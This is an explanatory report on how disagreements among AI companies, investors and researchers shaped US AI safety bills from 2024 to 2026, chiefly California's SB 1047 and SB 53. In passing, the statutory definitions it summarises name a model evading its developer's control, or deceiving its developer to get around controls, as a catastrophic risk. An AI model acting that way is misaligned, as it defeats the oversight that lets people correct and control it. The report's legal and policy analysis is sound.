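# How Divisions Among Technology Leaders Shape AI Safety Laws

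## What is in an AI safety bill, and who tries to shape it?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law meant to reduce the risk of severe harm, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, from the most capable artificial intelligence models. US lawmakers have written more than a dozen since 2024. California, New York and Illinois have enacted comprehensive ones, and Congress has enacted none. The people who build, fund and study these models disagree publicly about the bills, and companies that the same bill would cover have often taken opposite sides.

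AI safety bills focus on what the three state laws call "catastrophic risk". Most state AI law deals with other subjects. The 2026 statutes in a National Law Review survey, for example, cover companion chatbots, automated hiring decisions and the labelling of synthetic images. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

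The laws cover few companies. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models were above the computing threshold in mid-2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

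### The duties, from light to heavy

Lawmakers choose from a fairly small set of duties. The order below is rough because a light duty that is strictly enforced can burden a company more than a heavy one that nobody enforces.

1. Safety framework: the developer publishes its plan for finding and limiting severe risks. California's SB 53 (2025) requires one from every large frontier developer.
2. Incident reports: the developer tells the state when something goes badly wrong. Illinois allows 72 hours, California 15 days.
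3. Whistleblower protection: the developer may not punish staff who report dangers. Connecticut gave certain employees of large frontier developers this protection in May 2026.
4. Compliance audit: an outsider checks that the developer has followed its own framework and the law. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.
5. Independent risk evaluation: an outsider assesses how dangerous the model is, whatever the framework says. Three federal proposals would have a new regulator set up such evaluations.
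6. Liability: the developer answers in court for harm or for carelessness. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and let the state's Attorney General sue.
7. Power to block a model: the government can stop development or release. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

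SB 53's framework requirement is light because developers decide what goes into their plans. The law sets no safety standard; according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise little. But $1 million is a small sum for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about 0.2 percent of the total.

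Incident reporting covers less than the term suggests. If thieves copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the California and Illinois laws count the theft itself as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The laws focus on actual harm, with an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test built to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

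People often confuse compliance audits with independent risk evaluations. An Illinois auditor will assess a developer's internal controls and report whether it has "substantially complied" with the statute, so a developer that sets itself a lax danger threshold and keeps to it can pass. Even Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes these audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which goes further than the statute's wording. All three state laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls that a "self-described policy commitment", not a mandate.

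Proposals to test the model itself have mostly been federal so far. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists one such bill from that month, the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

A liability law can punish a developer for poor precautions before anyone is hurt, or only after a disaster to which they contributed. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, argued for the second approach in a letter on SB 1047, saying that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. But a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims, and deters only a company that believes the catastrophe could happen. Some bills instead offer a liability shield, which protects a developer from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the fight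 over SB 1047, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act.

AI safety bills differ in how they would block the release or operation of AI systems. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the developer making the first judgement of that risk. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026, would require government approval before each release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as requiring developers to keep the means to shut down their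 own systems.

### How a state bill becomes law

The main example here is California's procedure, which the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but anyone can suggest one, which gives outsiders their first chance to shape it. Three advocacy groups (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) originated SB 53, and state senator Scott Wiener carried it.

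Legislators normally wait 30 days before they act on a new bill. The Rules Committee then sends it to a policy committee, and if it costs money, it must also pass the Appropriations Committee. Outsiders have the most opportunity to influence the bill at this stage. They can testify at the hearing, and staff may include letters that arrive about a week ahead in their written analysis, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. The committee can pass the bill, amend it, hold it in what Californians call the suspense file, or reject it.

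An ordinary bill then needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The second house repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. A bill can therefore change a good deal after one house has approved it. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025. By early September, Assembly amendments had removed a compliance audit and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes that the committee's analysis attributes to "opposition concerns". Amendments can also add duties. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding third-party audits to SB 1047. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions of that bill.

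The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. The text is fixed by this stage, so outsiders can only lobby for or against the bill as written.

A bill's course can change more abruptly in other states. Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. On 21 May 2026 the state Senate replaced the entire text with an AI safety bill and passed it, and the legislature finished work on it eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. A separate bill with the same title, SB 3312, went back to committee on 22 May. In Utah, pressure from the federal government may have been decisive. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 cleared a House committee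 without dissent, the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

### Preemption

Federal law can also displace any state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. States can preempt local rules in the same way, as California and Illinois have both done for frontier AI safety. Companies that favour federal preemption usually complain of a "patchwork" of differing state rules that one company must follow at once.

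Depending on its wording, a federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. Section 9(b) of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling by barring states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a revision that would set a floor instead, letting more protective state laws stand. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years state laws on how developers build models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

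A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the response of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that "an executive order can't block states". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that preemption generally takes an act of Congress. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and the threat of losing grants.

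Illinois lets a developer satisfy its AI safety law by complying with a federal rule, provided the state has found that rule substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Who takes part, and what a position means

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have the most direct stake in AI safety bills. Investors also lobby, because they own shares in AI companies or fund start-ups that build on their models. Ghaffary (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists on SB 1047, as did OpenAI. Trade associations, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, lobby for many companies together. Researchers supply arguments and sometimes the basis for a bill; SB 53 drew on a report by experts whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had convened. Company staff occasionally speak against their employers'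 conduct. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month helped start a national argument about slowing AI down. Most of the other groups involved are advocacy groups and labour unions.

These groups rarely give legislators a plain yes or no. In July 2024, Anthropic used the heading "Support if amended" for a letter stating that it did not support SB 1047 as written. The company promised support if legislators made all its changes, and wrote that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. They made roughly half. Anthropic (2024) then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, which is neither support nor opposition. A group that chooses "Oppose unless amended" opposes the bill as written but may drop its opposition if legislators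 change it, which leaves room to bargain that flat opposition does not.

A company can also keep silent while its trade association objects. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed eight opponents of SB 53, all trade or business associations. An association's position may differ from a given member's, so the list does not establish what individual frontier developers wanted. Such lists are also imprecise. The Senate's analysis listed TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents, while the Assembly's recorded them as "oppose unless amended". The Senate's analysis also omitted Anthropic, which the Assembly's listed as a supporter.

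A company's public statements and private lobbying can differ for ordinary reasons. A chief executive who calls for regulation in general has not agreed to any particular clause. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on AI safety, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and that nobody knows how much oversight the companies would accept. In a private meeting, a lobbyist can ask for the removal of a single definition or penalty with little risk to the company's reputation. Lobbying registrations show who worked on a bill, but not what they asked for. Letters on file with a committee are therefore better evidence of a company's position than interviews. Changes to the bill's text are even better evidence of which requests succeeded, though they seldom show who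 made them.

### The main bills, 2024 to 2026

Outcomes are as of 4 December 2026.

| Year | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| 2025 | California SB 53 | Signed in September |
| 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Signed in December |
| 2025 | Michigan AI Transparency Act | Not enacted |
| 2026 | Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate |
| 2026 | Connecticut AI Responsibility and Transparency Act | Signed in May |
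| 2026 | Illinois SB 3312 | Returned to committee in May |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July |
| 2026 | Great American AI Act (US House) | Draft, split into separate bills |
| 2026 | Secure AI Development Act (US Senate) | Pending |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (US House) | Pending, under revision |
| 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Pending |
| 2026 | MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Pending |
| 2026 | SAFE AI Act (US House) | Discussion draft |

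## How did tech leaders divide over California's SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the AI industry fought over it until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic negotiated over the text and eventually concluded that the bill was probably worth having. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, supported it, and the field's best-known scientists were divided. The legislature still passed the bill by wide margins.

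### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up could fall under it, whereas the heavier duties in later state laws do not apply to such companies.

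The bill defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from acts by a model, with little human oversight, that would be crimes if a person committed them. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

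SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and publish a "safety and security protocol", essentially a safety framework. The bill was stricter than the later SB 53 because the protections in the protocol, if carried out, had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care. Before releasing the model, developers would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. They would also have needed a compliance audit every year from 2026.

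Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. The theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, even those that trained no models, to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

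SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a developer to comply after any violation, harmful or not. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. A company with good precautions could therefore escape liability even after a disaster.

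### The case against the bill

Most opponents said they shared Wiener's aim but disagreed with his approach. OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to California, rather than the federal government, making the rules. In a letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the risk of AI-assisted weapons was a matter of national security, that the expertise lay in federal agencies, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He thought states should keep to subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies having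 authority over the safety protocols but not to anything the protocols would contain. Kwon's argument also depended on Congress acting, and more than two years later it has still not enacted an AI safety law.

Meta worried about the bill's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In June, Meta vice-president Rob Sherman complained to Wiener of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for what others did with them. That fear had some basis, because the bill extended a developer's duty of care to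 copies that other people had modified, including copies stripped of their safeguards. But the developer owed only reasonable care, and the shutdown requirement applied only to copies it still controlled.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, did not mention that limit when she argued in a Fortune opinion article that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development (Li, 2024). She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might vanish, and that academics and students, who rely on open models, would suffer most. Her objection that the threshold was arbitrary was stronger. She was also right that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, though Wiener had not written it to address them.

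In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open software, told Wiener that they supported his goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise.

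Investors opposed the bill on behalf of start-ups. More than 130 founders signed a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. The claim rested on a clause in the early text that required developers to certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so honestly failing to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, made a more careful version of the argument on 2 August. It argued that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements useless.

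The firm also argued that the $100 million threshold did not protect small companies, since several start-ups in its portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million may spend it on several models and on salaries. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the text at that time set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. The firm also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce in violation of the US Constitution, but no court had to decide that claim.

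Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which the trade association NetChoice and its allies sent after the August amendments, made the general complaint that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

### The case for it

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI, but they disagreed about SB 1047. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, while Bengio and Hinton supported it, together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum". Under the bill, developers would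 not need a state licence, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. The four also thought it absurd to expect large companies to leave California, since the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they had their headquarters.

Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered Li directly. He too would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked. Meta was worried because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but Bengio concluded from the same fact that developers should look for dangers before release. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child sexual abuse images. This breached the model's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw it.

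Supporters described the bill as light because the largest companies had already promised, at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, to do most of what it required. This raised a fair question about what the law would add. Senator Scott Wiener answered that promises can lapse, because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they will face. Bengio added that a legal duty would put careful and careless companies on the same footing. Not every supporter stressed how light the bill was. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, Hinton praised the bill as a sensible balance but also called for "legislation with real teeth".

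Musk endorsed the bill in late August, shortly before the final votes. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, described him as a powerful voice at a critical moment, though Musk called the decision "a tough call". Imbue, a smaller AI company, also backed the bill and noted that it was one of the few companies that might one day train a covered model.

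### Staff who disagreed with their employers

In September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, which counted 113 names, cites a San Francisco Standard finding that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The 37 were few among thousands of employees, but they took some risk by publicly contradicting their employers.

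Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had already left OpenAI, were blunter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, they wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They pointed out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation, and that none of the federal bills OpenAI preferred would stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. They added that OpenAI had warned it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but had stayed. Kokotajlo believed that SB 1047 would have prevented, or quickly exposed, a 2022 episode in which he said Microsoft gave users in India an OpenAI model without the required approval. OpenAI answered that its policies protect employees' right to raise concerns.

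AI company employees had influenced the bill well before September. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter complaining that whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worried about were legal. An Assembly committee soon recommended wider protection, and Wiener's bill was amended to include it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she had helped add the clauses because people in the industry reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. The final text let employees report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

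### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company said its leaders had spent months drafting the industry's first safety policy and had still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building models would probably do worse, so the law should let developers decide what went into their safety protocols and hold them responsible if a bad protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

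That would be a strict rule compared with those for other products. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not hold the manufacturer liable, because it could have done nothing to prevent the attack. Anthropic argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse. It therefore accepted that developers have some duty to investigate and prevent catastrophic misuse by others.

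On 15 August, the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments Wiener had proposed. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that went to the governor.

| Request in July | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Granted |
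| Have developers publish a redacted protocol | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator | Partly: the division went, but an existing agency took over some powers and a new board would approve its regulations |
| Set a minimum cost for fine-tuning of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million only |
| Narrow the state's power to act before any harm | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
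| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused: 72 hours stayed |
| Drop identity checks on computing customers | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the protocol | Refused |
| Delete the catch-all clause on "other grave harms" | Refused |

Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, which Anthropic had criticised, with a duty to take reasonable care. He limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. The company had been willing to let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer ignored its protocol or lied about it. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by the bill's supporters, says that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A developer that misled the public without harming anyone would mainly have faced a court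 order.

How much Anthropic influenced the amendments is harder to establish. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* attributes them to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic", and the center was well placed to know, since its sister organisation co-sponsored the bill. But Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. When he explained the changes, Wiener mentioned both industry leaders and the open-source community, in remarks quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is the reasonable care clause, which closely follows the company's proposal.

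On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Anthropic most valued the requirement that companies adopt a protocol and tell the truth about it, since nothing then stopped them from publishing misleading accounts of their tests. It thought compliance was feasible. Its remaining worries were mostly that officials might go too far in the rules for auditors or in seeking court orders before any harm had occurred. Amodei also disagreed with OpenAI about waiting for federal legislation, because he thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

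Some supporters thought the company had asked for too much. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of its changes, although they preferred its specific requests to OpenAI's "scare tactics". The amendments also did not win over the main opponents. NetChoice and its allies acknowledged that Wiener had made them in good faith but still asked for a veto, and OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill six days after the committee vote.

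### The votes and the members of Congress

The Senate had first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1. In August the Appropriations Committee split along party lines, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The Assembly then approved the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate's tally was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six votes short. (Just after the votes, Wiener's office had announced different tallies of 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.)

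The opposition that drew the most attention came from Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August, saying that she rarely gave her views on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, eight House members from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed as it stood. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), "more harmful than helpful". In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still found substantial problems in its basic design.

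Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition to the bill had "nothing to do with elections".

The opponents cited one another for support. OpenAI's letter cited Lofgren and Pelosi. Garrison Lovely, a journalist critical of the veto, wrote in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that the House members and Pelosi had both cited Li's article. He complained that neither the article nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune disclosed in a note to Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

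### Newsom's reasons and the bill's text

Newsom had hinted at his doubts at an AI event in May. He said California had to respond to scientists such as Hinton who asked for regulation, but he warned lawmakers not to "chase a shiny object". He took no public position on the bill over the summer.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open models, which had taken up much of the summer's debate. He objected to how the bill chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

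Newsom first criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill partly met this objection by requiring a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027 to reflect which models posed significant risk. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. Newsom was right about that gap, but it was a strange reason for a veto, since the obvious remedy is a broader bill and he worried in the same passage about curtailing innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and writes the blog thezvi, singled out that passage for ridicule.

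Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting or used for critical decisions, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did apply to a model regardless of its use, so they would have bound the developer of a chatbot that customers used only to draft emails. But they concerned only critical harms, and the developer had to meet them for the model as a whole, not for each function. Rules based on use make sense for unfair hiring, where the danger comes from the setting, but much less sense for weapons, because someone who wanted help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot. Mowshowitz added that once a dangerous model is available, nobody can reliably enforce limits on what its users do.

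The governor's last complaint was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that institute's guidance and review their protocols every year, which left room for new evidence without delaying regulation until it arrived. Anthropic also thought the science was young and changing fast, but had concluded that a flexible law could cope. The bill's text does least to settle this objection, because the answer depends on how soon the danger will come.

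The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded on the day of the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). To show how seriously he took regulating AI companies, Newsom had noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading ones were in California. The sponsors used the same number to argue that his veto set back responsible development around the world.

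### Did the division decide the veto?

The letters and successive versions of the bill show that the division among tech leaders changed it. Anthropic asked for specific amendments and got about half of them, and employees who broke with their companies helped bring about the wider whistleblower protection. It is much less clear that the division or the lobbying decided the veto. Fortune (2024) described an industry campaign to defeat the bill, and Lovely considered the national Democrats the industry's most powerful allies, with a "big assist" from Li. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows why Newsom vetoed the bill.

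The veto message gives mixed evidence of tech leaders' influence on Newsom. His complaint about the threshold resembles Li's, and his preference for regulating uses resembles NetChoice's. But he dismissed OpenAI's main argument, and he had warned against overregulation in May, before most of these letters appeared. Anthropic's guarded approval did not save the bill, and it is unclear whether firmer support from the company, or support from a second large developer, would have.

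Newsom named Li, one of SB 1047's leading critics, to the group of experts whose report later informed SB 53. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

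## Why did AI safety laws pass in California and New York in 2025?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law mainly because they required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Anthropic endorsed the California bill, OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and the open resistance came from trade associations and investors. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

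### Newsom's expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment head Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener recalled on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it.

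Their final report, published in June 2025, still endorsed much of what Newsom had vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the experts favoured public disclosure of risks, mandatory incident reports, wider whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of safety practices. They cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning of what can happen when only the companies know how dangerous their products are. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that they barely discussed legal liability.

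Wiener introduced SB 53 before the experts had finished their report. At first the bill contained only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* shows that the version the Senate passed unanimously in May did not yet include the disclosure duties. Wiener added them in July, drawing on the report. Senators first voted on these duties, the core of the law, in September, when they passed the bill 29 to 8, a day after the Assembly had approved it 57 to 7.

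### From liability to disclosure

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly." SB 53 relies on embarrassment instead. Wiener accepted that a company with no safety policy could admit it, but he expected few to risk the public's reaction. The table shows what became of SB 1047's main provisions.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| CalCompute | Kept, still as a plan |
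| Threshold of 10^26 computing operations | Kept, but the heavier duties depend on $500 million in revenue instead of $100 million in training costs |
| Published safety plan | Kept, without the duty of reasonable care |
| Whistleblower protection | Narrowed to employees who work on severe risks |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Extended to 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
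| Penalties of up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | Cut to a maximum of $1 million per violation |
| Attorney General's access to unredacted safety plans | Dropped |
| Yearly compliance audit | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Means to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Identity checks on computing customers | Dropped |
| State board to oversee the rules | Dropped; a state department advises the legislature on definitions |

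SB 53 also created duties that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The second duty matters because a model can be dangerous inside a company well before its public release.

Most of the cuts came late. At the end of August, legislators removed the compliance audit, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. By 5 September they had also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and dropped the requirement to report thefts of model weights that caused no harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft alone is worrying because whoever fully controls a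 model can train away its safeguards. The newspaper counted only five companies that the bill would cover: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

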